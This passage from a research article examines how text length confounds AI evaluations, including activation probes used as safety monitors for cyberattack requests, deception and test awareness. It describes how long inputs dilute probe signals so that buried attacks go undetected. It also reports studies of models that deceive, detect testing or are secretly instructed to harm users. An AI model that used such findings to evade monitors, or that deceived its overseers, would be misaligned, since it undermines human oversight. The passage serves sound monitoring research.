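Althoubi also removed the part of each detector's score that length predicts, using ranks instead of raw values. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, counting hedges such as "maybe" and "wait" gave an AUROC of 0.807 before this correction and 0.474 after it. Longer answers contain more hedges, and Althoubi concludes that the count mostly measures length. A simpler correction, dividing the number of hedges by the length of the answer, gave an AUROC of 0.611, so hedges may still carry some information beyond length.

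A probe that reads the model's activations at the last token scored 0.466 before the correction and 0.510, about chance, after it. The correction can raise a detector's score when the detector gives long answers higher confidence even though they are more often wrong, because its link with length then hides whatever else it measures.

A corrected score can also be misleading. For Gemma 3 12B, the AUROC of hedge counting fell from 0.467 to 0.148, more likely because many of this model's answers contain the same number of hedges, perhaps none, than because hedging was a strong sign of a correct answer. Subtracting the number of hedges expected for an answer's length then ranks the longer of two such answers as more reliable. Ranking all answers this way would give an AUROC of about 0.11, since length alone scored 0.893 for this model on MATH-500.

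## Activation probes and length-matched data

Researchers use activation probes to detect hallucinations, harmful requests, deception and a model's awareness of being tested. Length can distort a probe's results in two ways. The texts in one class of the training data may be longer than those in the other, or the rule that turns token scores into a verdict may behave differently on long texts. The confounder may be the length of the prompt, the output or both, and controlling for one doesn't control for the other.

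### From token scores to one verdict

The simplest probe is linear. At each token it computes

score = *w* · *x* + *b*,

where *x* is the model's activation vector at that token, *w* is a vector of weights and *b* is a constant. Training chooses *w* and *b* so that the scores separate labeled examples, such as honest and deceptive answers. Each of the common rules for combining the token scores can let length in.

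Length can still affect a probe that scores only the last token. The activation there depends on all the earlier text and can encode how much of it there was, as the length direction that Fein and colleagues found in reward models suggests. The activation also depends on which token comes last. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) found in *Latent Undertow* that replacing a final question mark with a slash rotated the activation at the end of the message by 26 degrees, about three quarters of the typical angle between two different prompts. If an output limit cuts long answers off mid-sentence while short ones end with a period, a last-token probe could separate them by their final token alone.

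Averaging a probe's scores over all tokens dilutes a short signal in a long text. Suppose 20 deceptive tokens score +4 each and all other tokens score −1. The average is +1 for a 50-token answer but −0.9 for a 1,000-token one.

Taking the maximum has the opposite problem. If each harmless token has a 0.01% chance of crossing the alarm threshold, independently of the others, the probe raises a false alarm on 1% of 100-token texts and 63% of 10,000-token texts.

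An attention probe takes a weighted average over tokens and learns the weights. It can still dilute a signal, because the weights must add up to one. If one important token has 148 times the weight of any other, it gets 60% of the total weight in a text of 100 tokens but only 1.5% in a text of 10,000.

Adding the same ending to every text removes differences in the last token. David and colleagues tried this with a probe for malicious prompts. About three ordinary typing errors per message had cut the share of malicious prompts the probe caught from 97.4% to 85.4% at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Reading the activations after a short fixed suffix recovered almost all of this loss.

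*Telling FIBS* (2026) tests probes for sabotage and deception. It often appends a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and fills in the model's reply, once with "Yes." and once with "No." The final score is the difference between the probe's scores for the two replies. This subtraction cancels anything about the context that shifts both scores equally, which could include its length. It wouldn't help if length changed the difference itself.

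### Long inputs to Gemini

The clearest measurements of dilution and accumulated false alarms come from Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, they trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short inputs and also set the alarm thresholds on short inputs.

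They made the long harmless inputs by adding code to ordinary coding requests from their short test set until the inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They made the long attacks similarly, placing a harmful request before, after or within a large amount of code.

| Probe | Harmless inputs flagged: short | long | Attacks missed: short | long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of token scores | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
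| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| Maximum of a moving average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% |
| MultiMax | 0.3% | 7.8% | 15.3% | 0.4% |
| MultiMax with 20 heads | 1.1% | 82.1% | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Rolling attention | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| AlphaEvolve design | 0.1% | 1.7% | 9.7% | 4.8% |
| Attention, also trained on long inputs | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% |

The mean and attention probes missed most long attacks because the surrounding code diluted the signal. In Kramár and colleagues' own results, the attention probe flagged none of the harmless long inputs, although they write that attention weighting triggers too often on long inputs.

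Probes that take a maximum over token scores caught nearly all the long attacks but raised more false alarms. One such probe, MultiMax, adds up the highest token score from each of several scoring units, called heads. With 20 heads, it flagged 82% of the long harmless inputs.

The moving-average probe's false-alarm rate grew more slowly with input length than it would have if token scores were independent. With independent scores, a 1% rate on short inputs would have risen to about 60% at 900,000 tokens, even if the short inputs had been as long as 10,000 tokens. The measured rate was 13.6%. Neighboring tokens have similar activations, so their scores tend to be high or low together.

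The rolling attention probe performed much better. It computes an attention-weighted average within each ten-token window and takes the highest. Distant text can't dilute a signal inside a window, and a single stray token usually can't trigger an alarm. The AlphaEvolve probe did about as well. Its design came from an automated search in which a language model repeatedly rewrote the probe's code. Training an attention probe on long inputs also worked but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

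The long inputs contained far more code than the short ones, so length wasn't the only difference. Repeating the test with other kinds of filler would show whether some of the false alarms came from the code itself.

Kramár and colleagues studied only inputs and list probes on outputs as future work. The same arithmetic should apply when a model reasons for tens of thousands of tokens. But reasoning may repeat a suspicious idea many times, so results for a single request buried in code may not apply.

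### Probes for test awareness

If a model can tell that it is being tested, its behavior in the test may not predict its behavior in ordinary use. Several groups have trained probes to distinguish test prompts from ordinary requests and taken the probes' success as evidence that models can tell the difference. But test prompts also look different from ordinary requests. Many, for example, are multiple-choice questions.

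Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the context of a prompt from its format by using four groups of prompts.

| | Test | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | Questions from three standard benchmarks | User requests rewritten as benchmark questions |
| Free-form | Opening lines from a test of dialogue reasoning | Users' first messages to a chatbot |

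The standard way to train such a probe uses only the benchmark questions and the users' original messages. In Devbunova's data, the benchmark questions initially had a median length of 248 characters and the user messages 113, so a probe could have separated many of them by length. Devbunova used *histogram matching* to give the two groups similar length distributions. She divided the benchmark questions into 30 bins by length, then matched those in each bin with an equal number of user messages from the same length range. This left 1,076 prompts in each group.

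The probes were linear and read the last token of the prompt in Llama 3.1 8B. The first probe in the table was trained in the standard way. The second was trained on all four groups, so that format no longer revealed the context. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as tests.

| Probe | Benchmark questions | Dialogue test | User messages | Rewritten user messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
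| Standard training | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four groups | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The standard probe flagged nearly all user requests once they were formatted like benchmark questions, and none of the dialogue tests. It had mainly learned to recognize the format. Rewriting user messages in a formal, academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect on its results.

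Length probably doesn't explain the 94.5%. The rewritten messages were slightly longer than the originals, but the standard probe was trained on groups of matched length, so length could not have helped it much. However, the groups were matched by character count, and benchmark questions may contain more tokens per character because of their numbers and answer options.

Devbunova doesn't report how a probe performed before length matching. The fall from 94.5% to 7.2% came from changing the training data to separate format from context, so it doesn't measure how much length had contributed.

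The second probe's success is harder to interpret. Length matching covered only the benchmark questions and the original user messages. The dialogue lines were shorter than these and the rewritten messages were longer, so test prompts were shorter overall than ordinary ones, and length could have helped this probe. It was also evaluated on new prompts from the same four sources it had trained on, whereas the standard probe was evaluated on two unfamiliar sources. The second probe may therefore have learned to recognize only the dialogue test, not tests in general. Matching all four groups by token count and holding out one source of test prompts would address both problems.

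In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built their probes from 16 pairs of short prompts, with one prompt in each pair introducing a real user and the other an AI evaluator. The two prompts are nearly the same length, so the resulting direction is unlikely to reflect length much. But they then tested it on real conversations and prompts from an honesty benchmark, and these two sets differ in more than context. The AUROC exceeded 0.7 at the best layer of each of the six models.

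The readout rule mattered here too. For Nemotron, the largest model, the last-token score was near chance in most layers, while the average over all tokens separated the two groups in the middle layers. A researcher who tried only the last token might have concluded that those layers held no information about testing. A length-only AUROC on the same prompts would help show whether the average separated the groups by context or by length.

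### Correctness probes on matched token counts

A model can give a right answer and then judge it to be wrong, or the reverse. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, used such conflicts to test whether correctness probes detect the truth or the model's own opinion. Four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered mathematics problems and questions about which actor played a part in a movie. For each question, Lu kept one right and one wrong answer and asked the model whether each was correct. The main tests used only *conflict responses*, meaning right answers the model confidently rejected and wrong answers it confidently endorsed.

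Lu calculated two directions from the activations at the final token of the answer. The correctness direction is the average difference in activations between right and wrong answers, with the model's judgment held constant. The self-judgment direction is the average difference between endorsed and rejected answers, with correctness held constant. Lu fitted both directions on one subject and tested them on the other.

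The self-judgment direction separated endorsed from rejected answers with AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.93. The correctness direction separated right from wrong answers with AUROCs of only 0.17 to 0.44, so it tended to rank endorsed wrong answers above rejected right ones. The contrast in the table below is the first AUROC minus the second. A positive value means the self-judgment direction transferred better between subjects.

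Length was a plausible alternative explanation because, in mathematics, the average lengths of the two kinds of conflict response differed by more than one standard deviation for Llama and OLMo. Lu therefore sorted the responses into bands by token count and kept equal numbers of both kinds in each band. One version used ten fixed bands with about the same number of responses in each. For the other, Lu tried several sets of bands and chose the one in which token count alone gave an AUROC closest to 0.5. Both versions counted prompt and response tokens together.

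| Model and test subject | Responses kept | Contrast: all responses | optimized bands | fixed bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, movies | 56% | 0.450 | 0.429 | 0.429 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 18% | 0.302 | 0.293 | 0.277 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, movies | 27% | 0.601 | 0.625 | 0.622 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 37–38% | 0.138 | 0.415 | 0.394 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, movies | 22% | 0.422 | 0.418 | 0.488 |
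| Qwen2.5-14B, mathematics | 32% | 0.566 | 0.628 | 0.608 |
| OLMo 3 7B, movies | 81% | 0.761 | 0.772 | 0.772 |
| OLMo 3 7B, mathematics | 47% | 0.334 | 0.198 | 0.198 |

The contrast stayed positive in all 16 matched comparisons, and every 95% interval excluded zero. A difference in total length therefore can't explain the finding.

Matching discarded between 19% and 82% of the responses, mostly because one kind of response was rarer than the other, rather than because their lengths didn't overlap. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B had 168 rejected right answers and 1,719 endorsed wrong ones. Matching kept 336 responses, twice 168, so every rejected right answer must have had a partner of similar length. The counts follow the same pattern in five of the eight rows. Overlap was worst for Llama in mathematics, where about a third of the rarer kind had no partner.

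Llama's contrast in mathematics tripled after length matching, which suggests that differences in length had obscured part of it. OLMo's contrast fell by 40%, though the intervals before and after matching overlap. Matching can also change a result by changing which questions remain. Comparing each matched sample with random samples with the same number of each kind of response would help separate this effect from that of length.

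The matching used total length, so it could pair a long question and short answer with a short question and long answer. This matters little for the movie questions, where the answer is just a name, but more for mathematics, where responses include some reasoning. To control for output length separately, Lu subtracted from each score the part predicted by the number of response tokens and their average log-probability. All eight contrasts remained positive, ranging from 0.180 to 0.751. Llama's mathematics contrast rose to 0.280 and OLMo's fell to 0.180, the same directions in which they moved with matching.

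Lu also tested the directions on multiple-choice questions, where every answer was a single letter, so output length was constant. All 16 contrasts were positive, ranging from 0.091 to 0.581. Together with the matched results, this is good evidence that the pattern doesn't depend on output length, at least for models of this size and questions they get right only some of the time.

### Deception probes

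There is less evidence of this kind for deception probes. Their best-documented problem is that they react to surface features of a text. Gupta and colleagues tested two probes that other researchers had trained to detect deception in Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote prompts that led the model to produce false or deceptive-sounding text without trying to mislead anyone, so any detection was a false positive.

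The probes flagged at least 87% of the model's responses when it was being sarcastic, playing a game of "wrong answers only" or reciting an actor's line. When the model played a medieval peasant with mistaken beliefs, one probe falsely flagged 96% of responses and the other 4%. Both probes flagged fewer than 36% of responses that paraphrased or translated deceptive lines.

Output length probably doesn't explain the false alarms on recited lines, because these repeated the original deceptive responses. It might help explain the lower rates for paraphrases and translations. Gupta and colleagues averaged the probe's scores over the whole response. In their examples, the recited line stands alone, while the paraphrase and the translation come with an explanation of what the model has done. The explanation could lower the average even if the deceptive line scored high. Scoring only the tokens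 of the paraphrased or translated line would test this. In a checklist in the same paper, Gupta and colleagues ask researchers to match contrasting examples on length, but they did not do so in these stress tests.

In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained seven kinds of probe and tested them on four types of lie. For Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, most of the probes had AUROCs between 0.12 and 0.19 on lies in which the model denied having hazardous knowledge. These scores are far below 0.5, which means the probes usually rated these lies as more honest than the truthful answers. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the activations for such denials are the reverse of those for the ordinary lies in the training data.

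A probe that had partly learned length could also score below chance if lies were longer than honest answers in the training data but shorter in the test data. This is worth checking because a denial of knowledge can be very short, but Moustafa and colleagues report neither a length-only baseline nor a length-matched test.

Response length could affect their results at two points. The main linear probe was trained on individual tokens, which gives long answers more weight, as averaging the loss over tokens does in finetuning. In testing, the probe scored the average activation of the whole response. The paper also estimates the best achievable performance by training and testing a probe on separate halves of the same dataset, which gave AUROCs of 0.75 to 1.00. This estimate may partly reflect any difference in length between the lies and the honest answers in that dataset.

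Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, does control for length, but in the prompt. The paper's main measure isn't a linear probe. It represents a text's activations as a matrix with one row per token and calculates

residual rank = 1 − (sum of the 8 largest singular values ÷ sum of all singular values).

Singular values measure how much the activations vary along different directions, so the residual rank is high when the top eight directions capture relatively little of this variation. The residual rank can rise with length for purely mathematical reasons. A matrix with 12 rows has at most 12 nonzero singular values, so at most four beyond the top eight, while one with 15 rows can have seven.

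Nyoma asked Qwen2.5-1.5B about 20 geographical facts, either directly or within a role-play that called for a false answer. The role-play prompts were longer, so Nyoma padded the direct ones with repeated copies of "Note:" until the token counts matched. The padding raised the average residual rank of the honest cases from 0.160 to 0.179, compared with 0.238 for the lies. This closed about a quarter of the gap, but every lie still scored higher than the honest answer to the same question, and the AUROC stayed at 1.

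The experiment doesn't fully support Nyoma's conclusion that the remaining gap comes from deception and not length. Repeating one word probably adds less variety to the activations than the same number of tokens of ordinary text, so the padding may undercorrect for length. The lie prompts also shared a role-play template that the honest ones lacked. A better control would put honest answers in an equally long role-play, perhaps one that asks the character to tell the truth.

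Because this experiment matches prompts, it can't show whether deception probes would work on honest and deceptive outputs of equal length. Researchers could test this with existing datasets by selecting pairs of similar length.

### What a probe paper should report

Papers on probes should report the distribution of token counts in each class, separately for prompts and outputs, and the share of outputs that reached the token limit. Averages aren't enough, because two classes can have the same average length even if their length distributions hardly overlap.

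Researchers should also report the AUROC of length alone on the same test data. A value of 0.2 is as concerning as 0.8, because a probe can learn either direction. If length reaches 0.80 and the probe reaches 0.85, the probe might have learned little besides length, or it might detect something else that correlates with length.

Results on length-matched data help distinguish these cases. The paper should report how many examples of each class remain after matching, and the probe's AUROC before and after. Matching the training data as well would keep the probe from learning length. For a monitor with a fixed alarm threshold, researchers should also report false alarms and misses by length band, since a probe can rank long texts well against each other and still flag nearly all of them.

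## How the correction methods compare

A finetuned model can outperform its original under one length control and underperform it under another. In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) finetuned six language models on medical data. An AI judge, Gemma 4 31B, compared each finetuned model's answers with the original model's on 516 clinical cases. The finetuned Gemma 3 27B won 73.1% of all comparisons and 69.8% of those in which the two answers had similar lengths, so most of its advantage remained. On HealthBench, where a judge scores answers against physicians' checklists, a fixed penalty on long answers turned the same model's gain of 0.8 points into a loss of 1.4. These results come from different tests as well as different controls. Matching compares only answers of similar length, while the penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the score for every extra character.

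### What each method estimates

| Method | What it estimates | What it assumes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching or stratifying | The difference among answers of similar length | Both sides write enough answers of the same lengths to comparable questions | It discards most of the data, or keeps mainly the cases that training barely changed |
| Regression adjustment | The difference at a chosen length | The equation holds even at lengths one side seldom writes | It returns a figure without any comparable answers behind it |
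| Residualizing | The difference in the part of the score that length doesn't predict | The real effect is unrelated to length | It subtracts part of the effect |
| Rewriting | How the score changes when the same answer becomes longer or shorter | Other changes are absent or cancel out | It credits length with content or style that the rewriter added |
| Capping or truncating | What happens in the first *n* tokens | The limit affects both sides alike | It cuts off conclusions, warnings or late leaks |
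| Rates per token | Events per unit of text | The risk is the same at every token | It makes a wordy model look safe |
| Equal lengths from the start | The difference at lengths the researchers set | Equalizing lengths creates no other difference | The result may not hold at natural lengths |

Singhal and colleagues stratify by length in 20-token buckets, Devbunova uses histogram matching, and AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate uses regression adjustment. A fixed penalty such as HealthBench's resembles a regression adjustment, except that its coefficient comes from outside the experiment.

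### Overlap and lost precision

Matching answers by length works only when the two models' answers overlap in length, and training often removes that overlap. In the MeditronFO comparisons, two answers counted as similar in length if the finetuned model's answer had between 0.8 and 1.25 times as many words as the original model's, so a 400-word answer could match a 500-word one. The length ratio in the table is the median across questions.

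| Model finetuned | Length ratio | Win rate, all 516 pairs | Win rate, similar length (95% interval) | Similar pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | 1.20 | 89.1% | 85.8% (78.4–92.0) | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.27 | 73.1% | 69.8% (64.7–74.9) | 217 |
| EuroLLM 22B | 2.37 | 59.0% | 45.5% (31.8–59.1) | 44 |
| Apertus 8B | 2.44 | 75.3% | 59.5% (46.4–73.8) | 42 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 2.55 | 82.3% | 74.0% (62.0–85.0) | 50 |
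| EuroLLM 9B | 3.93 | 50.5% | 58.3% (24.8–91.7) | 6 |

Apertus 70B clearly keeps its advantage in the length-matched pairs. OLMo's win rate fell by eight points, but the interval for the matched pairs includes the original 82.3%, so the fall could be due to chance. Apertus 8B shows the clearest drop. EuroLLM 9B wrote the longer answer on 99% of the questions, and its six remaining matched pairs are compatible with almost any result.

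A win rate near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 98/√*n* percentage points, where *n* is the number of pairs. The margin is about 4 points for 516 pairs and 14 for 50, and reducing it to 5 points takes about 385 pairs. Only 8% of Apertus 8B's pairs had similar lengths, so getting 385 length-matched pairs would take about 4,700 questions.

Keeping only pairs of similar length loses precision and also changes which questions are compared. The 42 similar pairs for Apertus 8B come from the questions where finetuning changed the answer's length least, and it may have changed the content least there too. A lower win rate on them therefore doesn't prove that length produced the wins on the others. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues conclude that the results for Apertus 8B, OLMo and EuroLLM 22B partly reflect length, because the judge's preference also correlated with the length ratio (0.14 to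 0.16). Better content could produce the same correlation if it took more words. A second judge, Qwen3.8 27B, gave EuroLLM 22B a higher win rate on the similar pairs (52.3%) than on all pairs (49.8%), the opposite of what the first judge found.

A stricter length match discards even more data. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. In two tests, this model and an ordinary reward model each chose the best of 64 answers to each of about 3,000 prompts, and an AI judge compared their choices. A third test compared language models finetuned on each reward model's choices. To check for length bias, they kept only pairs of different answers whose lengths were within three tokens of each other. This left 100 to 250 pairs per test, and the answers from the paraphrase-trained reward model's side won 58%, 57% and 52% of them.

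With so few pairs, the margin of error is between 6 and 10 points. The 52% is compatible with no difference, and the 58% would be distinguishable from chance only with about 150 pairs or more. The check makes it less likely that length explains the improvement, but it can't establish that the improvement persists at equal length in all three tests.

### When the extra length is the improvement

Suppose a model answers 1,000 risky questions in 100 tokens each and never includes a safety warning. Training adds a 30-token warning to 600 of the answers and changes nothing else. A sound test passes only answers with a warning, so the pass rate rises from 0% to 60%.

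Matching answers to within ten tokens discards all 600 answers that have a warning. The other 400 are the same before and after training, so the estimated effect is zero. Regression adjustment also gives zero, because length predicts every score perfectly and leaves no variation for training to explain. Cutting each answer to 100 tokens gives the same result if the warning comes last.

This is overcorrection. The zero is a correct estimate for answers that did not get longer, but the training worked by making answers longer. Two further tests would show this:

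- Adding 30 tokens of neutral text to the original answers would leave their pass rate at 0%, so extra length alone doesn't earn a pass.
- Shortening the trained model's answers to 100 tokens, while keeping the warnings, would leave its pass rate at 60%.

Conditioning on length, which training affects, can also create a false difference. Suppose the original model's answers vary in length, and a second test measures how much help each answer gives. A 130-token answer from the trained model may contain 100 tokens of help and a 30-token warning, while a 130-token answer from the original model contains 130 tokens of help. At equal length, the trained model looks less helpful, even though training removed none of the help. Matching only answers to the same question would avoid this error, but it would again discard the answers with warnings.

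The HealthBench penalty subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds points at the same rate below that. A finetuned model therefore keeps a gain only if it improved by more than 1.47 points for every 500 characters it added. Apertus 70B gained 10.0 points with 1,810 extra characters, or 2.8 points per 500, and kept a gain of 4.6 points after the penalty. EuroLLM 22B gained 3.5 points with 2,301 extra characters, or 0.8 per 500, and scored 3.3 points lower than the original model after the penalty.

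The models improved most on the checklist items about completeness, so the penalty probably lowered their scores for useful content as well as padding. Whether 500 more characters are worth 1.47 points depends on what readers need, and a busy clinician and a worried patient might reasonably disagree.

### Subtracting length from the scores

Regression adjustment and residualizing can give different results even when both fit a straight line. Suppose the original model scores 50 at every length and the trained model scores 60. The original model's answers are split evenly between 100 and 200 tokens, and the trained model's between 200 and 300.

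Pooling all the answers gives average scores of 50 at 100 tokens, 55 at 200 and 60 at 300, which form a straight line. Residualizing subtracts this line from the scores. The original model's remainders are 0 and −5, averaging −2.5, and the trained model's are +5 and 0, averaging +2.5. The difference is now 5 points instead of 10, although length had no effect on either model's scores. Subtracting the line removes half of the improvement because the trained model also writes longer answers.

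A regression with separate terms for length and model recovers the full 10 points, as does matching at 200 tokens. Researchers who residualize can avoid the error by estimating the effect of length within each model and using the same slope to adjust both.

Li, Wu and Cui (2026), in *Verifiable but Not Predictable*, used both regression and exact matching to study how many propositions, or minimal units of meaning, human annotators find in a sentence. Token count alone had a rank correlation of 0.810 with the human counts. Three probes that used a sentence's embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning, had correlations between 0.768 and 0.827, and two of them did worse than token count.

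| Method of counting | Correlation with human counts | After controlling for length | Equal-length pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token count | 0.810 | −0.042 | Undefined |
| Part-of-speech rules | 0.659 | −0.179 | 41.6% |
| Best embedding probe | 0.827 | 0.490 | 69.8% |

The second column subtracts the part predicted by length from both the method's scores and the human counts. The last column uses 2,341 pairs of sentences with the same number of tokens but different human counts, where chance is 50%. Both controls show that the probe detects something besides length and that the rules don't. Their agreement is more convincing than either result alone because exact matching doesn't depend on the shape of the regression.

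This example also shows why zero correlation with length can be the wrong target. Sentences with more propositions are longer, so a perfect counter would correlate with length at 0.81, as the human counts do. By the bound given earlier for reward models, a counter uncorrelated with length could correlate with the human counts at no more than √(1 − 0.81²), or about 0.59. When a trusted measure of the property exists, a better target is that measure's relationship with length.

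A pilot for the same study shows that controlling for length doesn't protect against other mistakes. The pilot used 48 sentences and fitted one processing step on the test data. After controlling for length, a 2021 embedding model scored 0.14 and a modern one 0.58. With 5,062 training sentences and separate test data, the 2021 model scored 0.49, slightly above the two newer models, which scored 0.40 and 0.46.

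### Rewriting an answer twice

Rewriting changes the length of an answer directly, so researchers don't need to find answers that already have the same length. But a language model asked to change one thing usually changes others. It may, for example, correct typing errors or smooth out the prose. If researchers compare an original with its rewrite, they measure the effect of these changes too.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, address this by rewriting each answer twice. To measure how much a reward model *R* favors length, the method turns a long answer into a short one and then back into a long one. The estimate for that answer is

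*R*(rewritten short, then long again) − *R*(rewritten short).

For an answer that starts out short, the order is reversed, and the estimate is

*R*(rewritten long) − *R*(rewritten long, then short again).

RATE averages these differences over many answers. Both texts in each difference have been through the rewriter, so the traces of rewriting should cancel.

Reber and colleagues tested RATE by adding typing errors to movie reviews that began with a vowel, then measuring whether the first letter affected a reward model's scores, which it shouldn't. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant but also fixed the errors, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing these two versions suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points. When GPT-4o rewrote the review again to begin with a vowel, the score stayed at −5.6. RATE compares the two rewrites, so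 its estimate for this review is zero. Over the whole dataset, the RATE estimate stayed near zero however many errors the researchers added, while the estimate from a single rewrite became increasingly wrong.

A second test measured the effect of length on the scores of a classifier, used in place of a reward model, that rates how positive a movie review is. These scores should depend little on length. The researchers selected reviews so that positive ones were increasingly likely to be long. A simple comparison of long and short reviews then showed a large effect of length, while RATE still showed almost none.

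For several reward models that ranked highly at the time, simple comparisons of long and short answers gave much larger estimates of the effect of length than RATE did. Reber and colleagues suggest that "length bias" may be mainly an artifact of such comparisons. Fein and colleagues found that in newer reward models, reward and length were much less correlated among answers to the same prompt than across prompts, which is consistent with this. RATE estimates also suggested that a reward model from the company NCSOFT, built to correct an earlier model's biases, had reduced length bias less than it appeared to and might now penalize complexity.

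RATE's cancellation depends on two assumptions: the rewriter's unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and they add the same amount to the reward whether the answer is long or short. If a reward model scores polished prose higher only in long answers, for instance, the effect of the polish won't cancel.

The first assumption is hard to meet for length because a rewriter has to add content to lengthen an answer and cut content to shorten it. When it lengthens a shortened answer, it can't recover the lost details and has to fill the space with new material. RATE may therefore measure how much a reward model likes GPT-4o's elaborations and underestimate the reward for the useful detail in the original. Its low estimates for length are good evidence against a strong preference for this kind of added text, but weaker evidence about other kinds.

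The same idea could improve the padding tests of AI judges. Comparing the padded answer with a shortened rewrite of it, rather than with the original, would remove some of the difference in style.

### Setting lengths in advance

Researchers can avoid discarding pairs by collecting texts that are already similar in length. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang et al., 2024) tests AI judges on 350 pairs of right and wrong answers. Both answers in each pair came from GPT-4o, so that judges couldn't rely on differences in style between models. The right answers averaged 562 tokens and the wrong ones 561.

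Giving right and wrong answers the same average length stops a preference for length from systematically raising or lowering the scores of right answers, but the answers in each pair can still differ in length. The right answer could be 200 tokens longer in half of the pairs and 200 tokens shorter in the rest. A judge that always chose the longer answer would then score 50%. A judge that chose by content with 80% accuracy in three quarters of the pairs, and by length in the other quarter, would score 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 50% = 72.5%, so length bias could still lower a judge's score.

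This design needs questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, and only 347 of 1,400 knowledge questions qualified. It also removed one confounder but introduced another, because the test became harder for the model that wrote the answers, though this mainly affected one model at a time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged 64.3% of GPT-4o's pairs correctly but only 44.8% of pairs made from its own answers. (A verdict that changed with the order of the answers counted as wrong, so scores could fall below 50%.)

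Asking for short answers is simpler but gives less control. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss* (Amram, 2026) tested whether a model without chat training could identify which hidden instruction had produced a set of answers. Each question ended with a request for two or three sentences. The method compares how probable the same answer is under two descriptions of the assistant, which cancels much of the direct effect of length. It combined evidence from 30 answers to distinguish a model secretly instructed to want to harm the user from one without that instruction, with an AUROC of 0.94.

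Answers of two or three sentences can still differ considerably in length, and small differences add up when a detector combines 30 answers. In a related test on number sequences, the AUROC rose from 0.62 for one sequence to 0.96 for 30. If length alone had an AUROC of 0.55 for single answers, it could reach about 0.75 over 30, assuming independent answers and roughly normal scores. A length baseline should therefore combine as many answers as the detector does.

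A hard limit on output length can affect one model in a comparison more than the other. In the MeditronFO comparisons, 58 of the finetuned EuroLLM 9B's answers stopped at the 3,072-token limit, but none of the original model's did. The judge's preference for the finetuned model's answers fell as they became longer relative to the original's, perhaps because the longest ones were incomplete.

Truncating finished answers works best for events that occur at a specific point in the text, such as leaks, because researchers can cut both models' answers after the same number of tokens. Adding harmless text after a leak lowers a model's leak rate per token but doesn't improve its result under truncation.

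### A procedure for choosing a method

1. Decide which effect matters. If users will receive the answers as they are and the test is sound, report the uncorrected difference as the main result and use length controls to check the test.

2. Compare the distributions of length, the share of answers that reached the limit, and how well length alone predicts the outcome. If the limit cut off more answers on one side, raise it and run the experiment again before correcting anything.

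3. Find out why the lengths differ. If the construction of the dataset caused the difference, rebuild the dataset or match the examples. If training caused it, read a sample of the longer answers and record whether the extra text contains warnings, facts, repetition or something else.

4. Choose a matching tolerance and count the matched pairs before looking at their scores. If there are enough for a useful margin of error, match answers to the same question and also run a regression with a separate term for the model. If the results disagree, check whether the matched questions are unusual and whether the effect of length is really a straight line.

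5. If there is little overlap, collect new answers instead of relying on a regression to fill the gap. Ask both models for answers at several lengths, or rewrite answers twice. Check what each request or rewrite changed besides length.

6. For events with a location, compare the share of answers in which the event has occurred by the same token. Keep answers that ended earlier in the total.

7. Try the correction on a case with a known result. Add neutral text to half of a model's answers, and the corrected difference between the halves should be close to zero. Then add a necessary safety warning instead. If the correction removes that difference too, it can't distinguish padding from an improvement.
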